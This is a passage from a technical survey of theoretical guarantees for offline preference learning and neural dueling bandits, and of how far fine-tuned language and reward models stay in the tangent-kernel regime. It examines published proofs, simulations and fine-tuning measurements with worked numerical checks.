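$$\sqrt{H\,C_{\text{step}}\operatorname{Var}_\mu(\text{error in the return})},$$

where $C_{\text{step}}$ is the coverage of single steps and the variance is over recorded trajectories. In the LL-RR example the variance can be zero while the error is 1, so the inequality needs some restriction on the data.

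The two results are compatible if the recorded policy chooses each action from the current state alone. At each step, the chosen action changes the expected total error by some amount. The mean squares of these changes under the data sum to at most the variance of the total error, and their means under the target policy sum to the error in its relative return. Per-step coverage and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then give the bound. In the example, a policy that flips a new coin at each step would sometimes record LR and RL, and those records would settle the question.

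This helps little with language models, because the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. A state-action pair at the last step therefore already contains the complete answer, and its coverage ratio is that of the whole trajectory. Low coverage coefficients must come from a restricted class of rewards, in which comparisons between some answers give information about others.

### Joining the preference and tangent-kernel parts

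Bounding the functions' norm under the tangent kernel is such a restriction. Zhan and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, their coefficient is at most the length of the average feature difference between target and reference, measured against the recorded differences. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a similar quantity, a relative condition number. Replacing the features with summed gradients suggests the following guarantee, which is derived here and is not a published theorem.

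Let $Z(\pi)$ be the average contrast between a trajectory from $\pi$ and one from the reference, and let $V_n$ be the regularized matrix of recorded contrasts. Give each policy its predicted advantage over the reference minus $\alpha\|Z(\pi)\|_{V_n^{-1}}$, where $\alpha$ is the confidence multiplier for duels. If the transitions are known, the confidence theorem holds, and each prediction has linearization error at most $\epsilon$, then the highest-scoring policy satisfies

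$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\le2\alpha\|Z(\pi_{\text{tar}})\|_{V_n^{-1}}+4H\epsilon .$$

If the recorded contrasts satisfy $\sum_s z_sz_s^\top\succeq\frac{n}{C^2}Z(\pi_{\text{tar}})Z(\pi_{\text{tar}})^\top$, the first term is at most $2\alpha C/\sqrt n$. The log-determinant in $\alpha$ depends only on the recorded pairs, which is an advantage over the online case. The linear approximation must still hold on every trajectory that a candidate policy could produce.

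This example uses $C=2$, a log-determinant of 50 and 95% probability, and leaves out the terms for the reward's norm and the network's errors. The bound becomes tighter than the trivial one after about 4.3 billion comparisons if returns range from 0 to 10, and after about 23,000 if they range from 0 to 1.

| Work | Feedback | Data | Reward or value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | Score for one action | Fixed | Trained wide network (flawed as printed) |
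| Nguyen-Tang and Arora | Score for every step | Fixed | Trained wide network |
| Zhan and colleagues | Comparison of trajectories | Fixed | General class, exact maximum likelihood |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Comparison of trajectories | Collected online | Fixed kernel |

Two other papers give related results for single decisions, but neither analyses gradient descent on a neural network. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) uses kernels, but its learner chooses the contexts in which to ask for feedback, so the dataset is not fixed. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) fits a reward from a general class of functions to fixed comparisons, then subtracts an uncertainty term.

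### Where the combined guarantee breaks

Labels for whole trajectories are the most direct obstacle to using VIPeR, which needs a reward at every step. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (2022) divides one numerical score per trajectory among its steps. With comparisons, a learner could fit a reward first and run value iteration on it, but the penalty would no longer match the uncertainty. Suppose two perpendicular step features of length 1 always occur together, in 100 recorded contrasts, with a regularization of 1. The uncertainty width of their sum is 0.10, but a step-by-step penalty would use the sum of their separate widths, which is 1.42. FREEHAND penalizes the whole trajectory instead, but Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that its planning step is computationally hard in general.

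Learned transitions add a second source of error. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee then gains a term proportional to $H$ times the largest return, a product that equals 100 if $H=10$ and each step's reward is at most 1. With kernels, the learner estimates the next state's value using a function that itself depends on the data, so Pavlovic and colleagues need confidence bounds for every value function that could arise. They approximate these functions by a finite set. For $b=1.25$, halving the approximation error can multiply the logarithm of the set's size by 65,536. VIPeR avoids this problem by using a separate part of the data for each step. Pace and Schölkopf (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask for comparisons of trajectories simulated by a learned model, with pessimism where the model lacks data. Single-turn text generation avoids transition error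 because appending a token has a known result, but conversations with users do not.

When developers collect new comparisons from each version of the model they are improving, the pairs violate Zhan and colleagues' assumption of independent draws from fixed distributions. The ellipsoid argument still applies because it allows each contrast to depend on earlier outcomes, but coverage may stop improving. As the model settles on one way of answering, its two samples become alike and their contrasts shrink. If the squared length of the contrasts halves with every batch, all the batches together provide at most twice the information in the first, however many there are.

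Practical systems rarely compute a gradient penalty. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) notes that its pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network, and it offers the theory as a rationale for the common practice of keeping the trained policy close to the original one. That practice limits how far the policy moves from the data, but it penalizes a well-tested departure as much as an untested one of equal probability. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that momentum, learning-rate warmup and weight-decay schedules can take a network out of the tangent-kernel regime, and that few guarantees exist far from that regime.

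## Simulated bandit experiments and how they depart from the proofs

Published simulations of neural dueling bandits use networks with between 32 and 1,000 units per layer, far fewer than the proofs require. The simulations show that small networks can learn nonlinear rewards from comparisons, but they are weak evidence for the regret theorems because researchers run algorithms that differ in almost every step from the ones they analyse.

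### Two artificial rewards

Verma and colleagues tested NDB-UCB and NDB-TS on the rewards $10(x^\top\theta)^2$ and $\cos(3x^\top\theta)$. They gave the learner five options per round, each with five coordinates, and drew the coordinates of the options and of the hidden vector $\theta$ uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units. Over 20 repetitions, both algorithms had lower average and weak regret than three linear dueling algorithms. The ordering was the same when the rewards had larger coefficients. Regret rose as the number of options or coordinates increased from 5 to 25. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate them.

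The linear algorithms are weak baselines. Both rewards stay the same when $x$ becomes $-x$, and the inputs are symmetric around zero, so on randomly chosen pairs the best linear predictor gives every option the same reward. A linear learner can do better only when its own choices skew the data. For example, if it mostly selects options with positive $x^\top\theta$, the squared reward rises with $x^\top\theta$ among those options. Beating a linear learner shows that the network can fit a symmetric function, but not that its exploration bonus is effective.

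### Departures from the theorem

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient features | At the starting weights | At the current weights, recomputed every round for all past pairs |
| Scaling of the gradients | Divided by $\sqrt m$ | Not divided |
| Penalty | $\frac12m\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ | $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ |
| Training | Exact minimum of the loss in every round | 50 gradient steps every 20 rounds |
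| Bonus multiplier | Computed from a formula | 1 |
| Size of the reward | At most 1 | Far above 1 for the squared reward |
| Inputs | Length 1 | Uniform coordinates, with no scaling mentioned |
| Width, for 2,000 rounds | At least $10^{33}$, after correcting the exponents | 50 |

Verma and colleagues disclose the changes to the gradients, penalty and training, and say the simpler scaling and penalty are common practice in neural bandits.

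The log-determinant argument no longer holds when the learner recomputes the gradients. It requires each past duel's term in $V_t$ to stay fixed, but in the experiment the learner rebuilds the whole matrix from new features each round. A direction that past duels covered can become uncertain again after the weights change, so the proof no longer bounds the sum of the widths. The practical version may still explore better, because it measures uncertainty with the features the network currently uses.

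Leaving out the division by $\sqrt m$ matters only if the network's output includes NeuralUCB's factor of $\sqrt m$. The omission is then equivalent to dividing the regularization in $V_t$ by 50, which makes the width of an unexplored direction about seven times larger. Verma and colleagues define the output without that factor, and under their definition the two omissions cancel.

The penalty is a bigger change. With $m=50$ and $\lambda=1$, its coefficient falls from 25 to 1, and it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values. The earlier bound on weight movement compared the loss before and after training. If the network starts with zero output, the same comparison now gives only

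$$\|\theta_t\|^2\le\|\theta_0\|^2+\frac{t\log2}{\lambda}.$$

For the width-50 network in the earlier example, whose starting weight vector has length 11, this allows a length of 39 after 2,000 duels. The weights could therefore move by up to 50, compared with 7.4 under the anchored penalty. With plain weight decay and no data, the loss is lowest at zero weights. Every gradient of a network with hidden layers is zero there, so the exploration bonus vanishes when uncertainty is greatest. Fifty gradient steps may be too few to bring the weights close to zero.

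NeuralUCB's analysis would require about 6,000 gradient steps, times a logarithmic factor, in every round of a 2,000-round run.

### What the squared reward does to the curvature constant

The cosine reward respects the theorem's limit of 1, so reward differences stay below 2 and $\kappa$ is 0.105. The squared reward exceeds that limit, reaching $10\|\theta\|^2$ for inputs of length 1. The average of $\|\theta\|^2$ is $5/3$, so rewards range from 0 to about 16.7, and a difference of 16.7 makes $\kappa$ about $6\times10^{-8}$. If the inputs are not scaled, the largest possible reward for a typical $\theta$ is about 62, and $1/\kappa$ is around $10^{27}$.

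A bound proportional to $1/\kappa$ then becomes useless, but the learner's task gets easier in one respect, because lopsided duels have almost no noise. With inputs of length 1, the best of five options has a reward about 4.7 above average and wins 99% of its duels against an option of average reward. A learner that only ranks options does not need to distinguish a gap of 5 from one of 15. Verma and colleagues raised the coefficient from 10 to as much as 40, which lowers $\kappa$ to about $10^{-29}$ even with scaled inputs, and the neural algorithms still beat the linear ones.

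### The prescribed multiplier

Verma and colleagues write the bonus as $\nu_T$ times a rescaled width, $\sqrt{\lambda/\kappa}\,w_t$. In the notation used so far, $\nu_T=\alpha_T\sqrt{\kappa/\lambda}$, and for $\lambda=1$ this is

$$\nu_T=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_{\text{pair}}+2\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa}}+S+\sqrt\kappa .$$

The experiments set it to 1. The table gives the prescribed value for $\delta=0.05$, the confidence level in the experiments. The table leaves out $S$, the bound on the reward's norm, which would be added to every row.

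| Reward | $\kappa$ | Pairwise effective dimension | Prescribed $\nu_T$, without $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.105 | 0 (the lowest conceivable) | 7.9 |
| Cosine | 0.105 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Cosine | 0.105 | 1,600 | 124 |
| Squared, inputs of length 1 | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 0 | about 10,000 |

An effective dimension of 25 matches the earlier example in which the same five options return for 1,000 rounds. The value 1,600 is roughly what Vakili and colleagues' growth rate, $T^{0.8}$, gives when $T$ is 10,000, the number of inputs in a 2,000-round run, ignoring constants.

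With these multipliers, a learner following the theorem would spend much or all of a 2,000-round run choosing challengers for their uncertainty and mostly ignoring their predicted rewards. Suppose that past duels have compared options along one direction $n$ times, with contrasts of length 1. For the cosine reward, the bonus in that direction is $\nu_T\sqrt{9.5/(n+9.5)}$. It falls below 2, the largest difference between any two rewards, after about 720 duels if $\nu_T=17.5$ and about 37,000 if $\nu_T=124$.

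The value 1 came from a search over multipliers for the linear algorithms on the squared reward, and Verma and colleagues used it for the neural algorithms without further tuning. If anything, this slightly disadvantages the neural algorithms, but it also means the confidence theorem does not cover the intervals used in the experiments.

### The variance-aware method

Oh and colleagues tested NVLDB, their last-layer method that weights duels by estimated variance, on the same two rewards and a third quadratic one. They scaled each input vector to length 1. All versions of NVLDB had lower regret than NDB-UCB, NDB-TS and two linear algorithms. NVLDB was also faster, completing 2,000 rounds in 1.7 minutes on average, compared with 48.8 minutes for NDB.

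NVLDB and NDB had different training schedules, which complicates the comparison of their regret. NVLDB took 20 gradient steps after every round. Oh and colleagues ran the official NDB code unmodified. If that code follows the published schedule, NDB took 50 steps every 20 rounds, an eighth as many as NVLDB. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more training from that of last-layer exploration or variance weights.

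They also fixed their bonus multiplier at 1, noting that the theoretical value is hard to compute. Most of its terms are known, however. Their formula gives about 6,200 for 2,000 rounds, five coordinates, 20 gradient steps, a variance floor of $\epsilon=1/\sqrt5$ and $\kappa=0.105$.

Longer runs on the squared reward come with numbers. The table gives cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds.

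| Coordinates | Width | Pair selection | 2,000 rounds | 6,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | Leader and challenger | 1.66 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 500 | Highest optimistic sum | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1,000 | Leader and challenger | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1,000 | Highest optimistic sum | 1.73 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 20 | Not stated | Leader and challenger | 9.33 | 6.79 | 6.05 |

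Doubling the network's width lowered regret for one selection rule and raised it for the other, so these results show no sign of an error that shrinks as width grows.

It helps to know what guessing would achieve. With inputs and $\theta$ drawn as the paper describes, a learner that picks pairs at random has an average regret of about 4.7 per round with five coordinates. By that standard NVLDB learned the five-coordinate task well. With 20 coordinates, random choice gives about 5.6, which is lower than every value in the last row. Either the learner did worse than chance over 10,000 rounds, or the table adds the shortfalls of both options instead of averaging them. In the second case chance is about 11.1, and the learner lost a little over half as much. (The main text attributes the 6.05 to a run with 100 coordinates, the supplement to one with 20. The figure for random choice is nearly the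 same in both.)

Oh and colleagues turned three real classification datasets into duels. Outcomes were noisy on Magic and Covertype, with a baseline win probability of 0.7, but on Statlog the option with the higher class number always won. There, the variance-aware method had a regret of 0.017 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.199 without the variance weights. This setup favours the weights, as intended, because no outcome ever contradicts another, so the learner can safely give more weight to duels whose outcomes it already estimates as certain. The setup also falls outside their theorem, because a win probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite reward difference and makes $\kappa$ zero. On the noisier artificial tasks, the weights usually helped, but the unweighted version sometimes did better.

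### Feedback that arrives late

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapts NDB-UCB to users who answer after a random delay or not at all. An answer counts only if it arrives within $M$ rounds, which happens with known probability $\rho$. The adapted algorithm, NDB-DF, records a win for the first option as $1/\rho$ instead of 1, and a loss, a pending answer or a missing answer as 0. For duels more than $M$ rounds old, the expected value of this record equals the true win probability. The regret bound is $M/\rho$ times the usual one.

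The NDB-DF simulations used quadratic and cubic rewards with 20 options and 20 coordinates. NDB-DF had lower regret than both a version that trains only on the answers received and one that fills in pending answers with the network's own predictions. These results are also presented as curves.

The explanation that Wang and colleagues offer for the first comparison is doubtful. They attribute the baseline's failure to bias and lack of data. But if the delay does not depend on the outcome, as their model assumes, leaving out missing answers causes no bias and only shrinks the dataset. With fixed pairs, it is even the more precise method. For a duel with win probability $p$, the large-sample variance under their weighting is larger by a factor of

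$$\frac{1-\rho p}{1-p},$$

which is 1.2 for $p=0.5$ and $\rho=0.8$. The advantage of NDB-DF probably has another source. One candidate is the way it treats pending duels. The leader is always the first option, so recording an unanswered duel as 0 counts it as a loss for the leader. This temporarily lowers the leader's predicted reward and makes the learner try other options, which may be useful extra exploration. Running the baseline with a larger bonus would test this.

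### Does the gradient bonus earn its cost?

The experiments above don't answer this question because none compares the gradient bonus with a network that explores without the bonus, an ensemble of networks, or a plain kernel method.

Setting the bonus to zero does not provide the missing comparison, because under the leader-and-challenger rule a learner without a bonus would only duel the leader against itself, which is uninformative. Oh and colleagues found that moderate bonus multipliers work best and that regret rises when the multiplier is too small, but self-duels alone could explain that rise. A fairer test would keep the same network and leader but pick the challenger at random or take the option with the second-highest prediction. Verma and colleagues suggest replacing the bonus with occasional random choices when it is too slow to compute, but they don't report testing this.

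Studies with numerical rewards also leave open whether gradient-based confidence widths are worth computing. Salgia and colleagues compared NeuralGCB with other neural methods and a linear one for 2,000 rounds on three artificial rewards and two classification datasets. NeuralGCB had the lowest regret, but all the neural methods used gradient widths, so the result concerns only how to use them. In tests by Deb and colleagues, NeuFastCB, which explores without confidence widths, beat NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling, but only in their diagonal versions.

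Unusually, Salgia and colleagues set each algorithm's multiplier to its prescribed value in their experiments. This is feasible with numerical rewards and little noise. With a noise level of 0.1 and $S=4$, as in their artificial tasks, the main terms of the NeuralUCB multiplier come to about 5 if the log-determinant is 100, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Multipliers for duels are much larger because of the noisier outcomes and the factor $1/\kappa$.

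They also report lower regret for networks with a smoother activation, in line with their theory. However, those networks were also wider (30 units instead of 20 on the artificial tasks, and 80 instead of 50 on the real ones), so the activation may not be the only cause.

### Reading a falling regret curve

Verma et al. and Oh et al. both say that their experiments corroborate the theory. A flattening regret curve shows that the learner improves with experience on that task, but it cannot show that regret is sublinear, because sublinearity concerns runs of unlimited length.

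The published numbers do not rule out linear regret. With five coordinates and width 1,000, NVLDB's leader-and-challenger version had a regret per round of 1.37, 0.65 and 0.42 at the three checkpoints, with standard errors or deviations of 0.22, 0.09 and 0.04. A learner that loses 2,700 early on and then 0.15 in every round has linear regret, and its regret per round at the same checkpoints would be 1.50, 0.60 and 0.42, all within those margins. Oh and colleagues describe regret per round as falling like $T^{-1/2}$, but with 20 coordinates it falls only like $T^{-0.27}$.

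These runs could neither contradict nor support the theorems. Networks of width 50 or 1,000 do not meet the width condition, so high regret would not have been evidence against the proof. At these run lengths, the bound for NDB-UCB also exceeds the largest possible regret, so even a learner that guesses would satisfy it.

Simulations could test the theory more directly, because researchers know the true reward. They could count how often the true reward difference falls within the bonus of the predicted difference, and repeat the count at several network widths with the anchored penalty and initial gradients restored. If fewer differences fell outside that range as the network widened, the result would support the confidence theorem, regardless of the regret curve. These papers report regret instead, and none reports how far training moved the weights or changed the kernel.

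## What happens to the tangent kernel when networks and reward models are fine-tuned

Researchers have measured how far trained image classifiers and language models depart from their linear approximations. Networks that started from random weights left the linear regime early in training, while networks fine-tuned from pretrained weights stayed close to it on some tasks but not others. Fine-tuning is the relevant case for RLHF because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that predicts words with a head, a layer that outputs one number.

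### Three measurements

The simplest measurement is the relative weight change, $\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|/\|\theta_0\|$, which is small in lazy training.

A more direct one compares the kernel before and after training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compute the tangent kernel matrix on the same inputs at both times and define the kernel distance as

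$$1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_0K_t)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_0^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_t^2)}} .$$

The kernel distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices, treated as vectors. It ignores scale, so doubling every entry gives a distance of zero. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the relative change of the individual entries. This average reflects a doubling, but entries that start near zero can dominate it.

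The remaining measurement is the accuracy gap between a network and its linearization, the Taylor expansion around its starting weights. One version, post-hoc linearization, evaluates this expansion at the trained network's final weights. The other, linearized training, fits the expansion to the data, much like a kernel method that uses the gradients at the starting weights.

The earlier two-weight model $h=\alpha ab$ with $\alpha=1$ shows how these measurements can disagree. Training more than doubles its kernel, but the cosine distance is zero because the example has only one input, which makes the kernel matrix a single number. The two versions of the accuracy gap also disagree. Linearized training reaches the target of 1 exactly and leaves no gap, while post-hoc linearization predicts 0.786, the final value of $b$, which shows that training was not lazy. Success in linearized training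 shows that the starting gradients are good enough features for the task, whether or not the real network used them.

### Why a small weight change does not show laziness

If the two-weight model had a third weight of 1,000 that didn't affect the output, the relative weight change would fall from 83% to 0.08%, but the kernel would still grow by a factor of 2.24.

Real networks can do something similar without any useless weights. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix with random entries of variance 1/4,096 has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 64. It roughly preserves the length of a typical vector. Adding a matrix $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1, moves the weights by only 1.6%, but for an input that points along $v$, the change in the layer's output is about as long as the original output. The layers above then receive a very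 different input, and their gradients change too.

Training tends to produce concentrated changes like this, because each example's gradient for a layer is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and error signals. The regret proofs rule out such changes only for very wide networks. With 4,096 units and 2,000 duels, the bound in the proofs still allows a movement of 0.82, almost as much as in this example.

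### Networks trained from random weights

Fort and colleagues tested how long the starting kernel remains useful. They trained ResNet20, a small convolutional network, in the ordinary way on two standard sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After some number of epochs (passes through the data), they linearized the network at its current weights and trained only the linear model from there. Linearizing at epoch zero gives the classic tangent-kernel method with random features.

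Three or four epochs of ordinary training cut the linear model's error to a third or less of its value with the starting kernel. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model matched a network trained normally for all 200. The kernel changed fastest at first, then drifted at a slower, steady rate. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so drops in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

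The step size explains only part of the gap between the network and the linear model. When Fort and colleagues replaced the linearized phase with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, the real network still did better than the linear model if the switch came within the first few epochs. With later switches, the two performed similarly. The results were similar for a wider residual network and a simple convolutional one.

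These results count against the kernel used in the bandit proofs, because it is built from the gradients at the random starting weights, which were the least useful gradients in this experiment. But the results also suggest that a network might behave almost linearly if training starts from weights that already encode good features, as it does in fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning a language model with a prompt

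Malladi and colleagues tested this idea on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. They used 14 text classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random samples of the training data. To classify a film review, for example, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". This needs no new layer, so the pretrained model often does better than chance before any fine-tuning.

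The next table gives results for post-hoc linearization with 64 examples per class. The last column is the share of fine-tuning's accuracy gain that the linearized model recovers.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment (SST-2) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| Review sentiment (MR) | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
| Sentiment in five grades (SST-5) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
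| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| The same question, other data (SNLI) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

Malladi and colleagues conclude that 8 of the 14 tasks consistently show kernel behaviour. A task qualified if kernel regression on the starting gradients reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance, post-hoc linearization recovered at least half of the gain, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries stayed below 2. They chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

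The kernel threshold is loose, since it allows every entry to almost triple. SNLI is well within it, with an average change of 0.62, but its linearized model recovers only about a quarter of the gain. The average change for SST-2 is 0.34. A moderate kernel change can therefore occur whether the linear approximation is good or bad.

Whether training is lazy also depends on how developers choose its hyperparameters. On a news classification task, the kernel method nearly matched fine-tuning, but the best fine-tuning run with the Adam optimizer did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning-rate search, which selected a large rate because it gave the best accuracy. Fine-tuning with a smaller rate might have solved the task lazily.

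Adam raises a difficulty of its own. It rescales each weight's gradient, and early in training it acts roughly as if it used only the gradient's sign. The matching kernel, as Malladi and colleagues derive it, is

$$K(x,x')=\big\langle g(x;\theta_0),\,\operatorname{sign} g(x';\theta_0)\big\rangle .$$

The kernel that Malladi and colleagues derive for Adam changes value when $x$ and $x'$ are swapped, so it is not an inner product of features. The regret proofs need an inner product for both the confidence ellipsoid and the log-determinant. Malladi and colleagues also cite work by Littwin and Yang, which found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

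### Adding a new head

The linear approximation does worse when the network has a new head, as a reward model usually does. Malladi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base without a prompt, using a new output layer that they first fitted with the rest of the network frozen. The table compares the fine-tuned network with kernel regression on the network's gradients at the start of fine-tuning.

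| Examples per class | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, kernel | MNLI, fine-tuned | MNLI, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 35.2% | 34.9% |
| 64 | 85.6% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| 512 | 91.4% | 85.9% | 77.8% | 57.6% |

More data narrows the gap on sentiment but widens it on MNLI, from almost nothing to 20 percentage points. With a prompt and 512 examples per class, the MNLI gap is 11 points. Preference datasets are usually much larger than these datasets, and judging whether an answer fits a question seems more like MNLI than sentiment classification, though that is a guess.

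Malladi and colleagues proved that prompt-based fine-tuning becomes lazy as the network widens, under a condition that a reward model cannot meet. Before any fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output must vanish on every training example as the pretrained network becomes infinitely wide. This means a wide enough pretrained model must already solve the task. They note that a randomly initialized head violates this condition. For a duel with predicted reward difference $\Delta$, the derivative on a win is $\sigma(\Delta)-1$, which equals $-\tfrac12$ at any width if the head gives every answer a reward of zero.

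Preference data violate the condition even without a new head, though their paper does not make this argument. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer B to C. A model that predicts exactly 0.6 has a derivative of −0.4 on each win for B and 0.6 on each loss. These derivatives average to zero, but the theorem requires the derivative to vanish on each example. A version of the theorem for noisy labels would have to use the fact that they cancel on average.

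It is also unclear how well the condition describes classification tasks. Malladi and colleagues compared the average derivative in RoBERTa-base (width 768) with that in RoBERTa-large (width 1,024), which is also deeper. In the larger model, it was lower on four of the nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three.

### Networks forced to stay linear

The other approach is to make fine-tuning linear rather than assume it is. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) studied CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on eight image classification tasks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, linearizing the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and training the linearized model.

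Their main tables cover models that combine all eight tasks, both as absolute accuracy and relative to the accuracy on each task alone. Dividing one average by the other gives rough estimates for single tasks:

| Model | Fine-tuned normally | The same weights, linearized | Trained as a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 96% | 84% | 95% |

Ordinary fine-tuning was not lazy, since linearizing the fine-tuned weights lost 12 to 23 points of accuracy. A model trained to be linear, however, came within a few points of ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained gradients are therefore good features for these tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning does not rely on them alone. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added up the weight changes from all eight tasks, the linear models did better than the normally fine-tuned ones, with a combined accuracy of 88.5% compared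 with 85.1% for the larger model.

A milder option is to penalize movement away from the pretrained weights, as NeuralUCB and the neural dueling bandits do with their random starting weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty and recorded how far the weights moved and how far the network's outputs lay from those of its linearization. On SST-2 they found:

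| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight movement | Distance from the linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the network closer to its linearization. This holds for strong penalties, but raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 moved the outputs further from the linear model even though it reduced weight movement by 72%. Weight distance alone is therefore a poor guide to laziness here too.

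The two models may still disagree substantially. On SST-2, the reported Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is between 0.32 and 0.58. If these are averages per example, 0.55 is about the divergence between a predicted probability of 0.9 and one of 0.4. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, the divergence is lower, between 0.11 and 0.21.

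Their theorem does not close the gap. For squared loss, with $\ell_f$ and $\ell_g$ for the largest rates at which the outputs and gradients change as the weights move, and $e_0$ for the total error before fine-tuning, the distance from the linearized outputs after training time $t$ is at most

$$2\ell_f^2e_0\Big(\frac{4\ell_ge_0}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

This bound grows in proportion to $t$ in long runs, and a term of $2\ell_f^2e_0t$ remains as $\lambda\to\infty$. The bound stays positive even for an exactly linear model, where $\ell_g=0$, so part of it does not measure nonlinearity. The theorem does not cover the cross-entropy loss used for preferences, although the experiments used that loss.

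The measurements above support the linear approximation on some tasks, mainly easy ones with little data. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds its method on this approximation and describes it more broadly, as empirically supported for pretrained language models.

### A trained head, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Linearity is exact, approximate or doubtful depending on how much of the network developers train. The parameter counts below are for RoBERTa-base with a reward head that outputs a single number, and the LoRA counts exclude the head.

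| What developers train | Parameters | Linear in those parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the head, on frozen features | 768 | Yes, exactly |
| LoRA of rank 8 on 24 attention matrices | 294,912 | No |
| The whole network | 125 million | No |

If fine-tuning changes only the head, the reward is $w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the frozen network's last hidden layer. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $\phi(x)$, which does not depend on $w$, so the kernel $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ stays fixed during training and no width condition is needed. Starting at $w=0$ makes the initial output exactly zero. Theory for linear dueling bandits applies directly, but the true reward has to be close to a linear function of the features.

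LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$. In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, $B$ starts with random entries and $A$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is initially zero. The gradient with respect to $B$ is also initially zero, and the gradient with respect to $A$ is $B^\top\nabla_Wh$, a random projection of the full gradient. Because random projections roughly preserve inner products, Malladi and colleagues can show that the LoRA kernel approximates the kernel of full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough, and that LoRA is then lazy whenever full fine-tuning is.

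At rank 8, the approximation for a single matrix is crude. If the gradient $\nabla_Wh$ has rank one, its squared length after projection varies by about 50% between random draws. Summing the squared lengths over 24 independently projected matrices that contribute equally reduces the variation to about 10%.

LoRA also has a source of nonlinearity that full fine-tuning lacks, because its correction is a product of two trained matrices. This is the same structure as the two-weight model, with $B$ corresponding to $a$ and $A$ to $b$. Even if the network were linear in $W$, LoRA training would leave the linear regime once $A$ grew large enough for $B$ to change noticeably. Keeping $B$ fixed at its random starting value would remove this source of nonlinearity, but not the nonlinearity of the network itself.

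The evidence for full fine-tuning is mixed and depends on the head. If the head starts at zero, the output does not initially depend on the other layers, so their gradients are all zero and the starting tangent kernel is exactly the frozen-feature kernel. This holds for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. An exploration bonus built from these starting gradients is therefore the same as last-layer exploration. As soon as the head moves, the inner layers' gradients become nonzero, and the starting kernel does not include them. In the two-weight model with $\alpha=1$, where $b$ is the head, the inner weight contributes nothing to the kernel at the start and 28% of it at the end.

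### Averaging weights as a test

Interpolating between two fine-tuned models gives a cheaper, indirect test. If both start from the same weights and stay in the linear regime, a network with their averaged weights outputs the average of their outputs:

$$h\Big(x;\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}2\Big)=\frac{h(x;\theta_1)+h(x;\theta_2)}2 .$$

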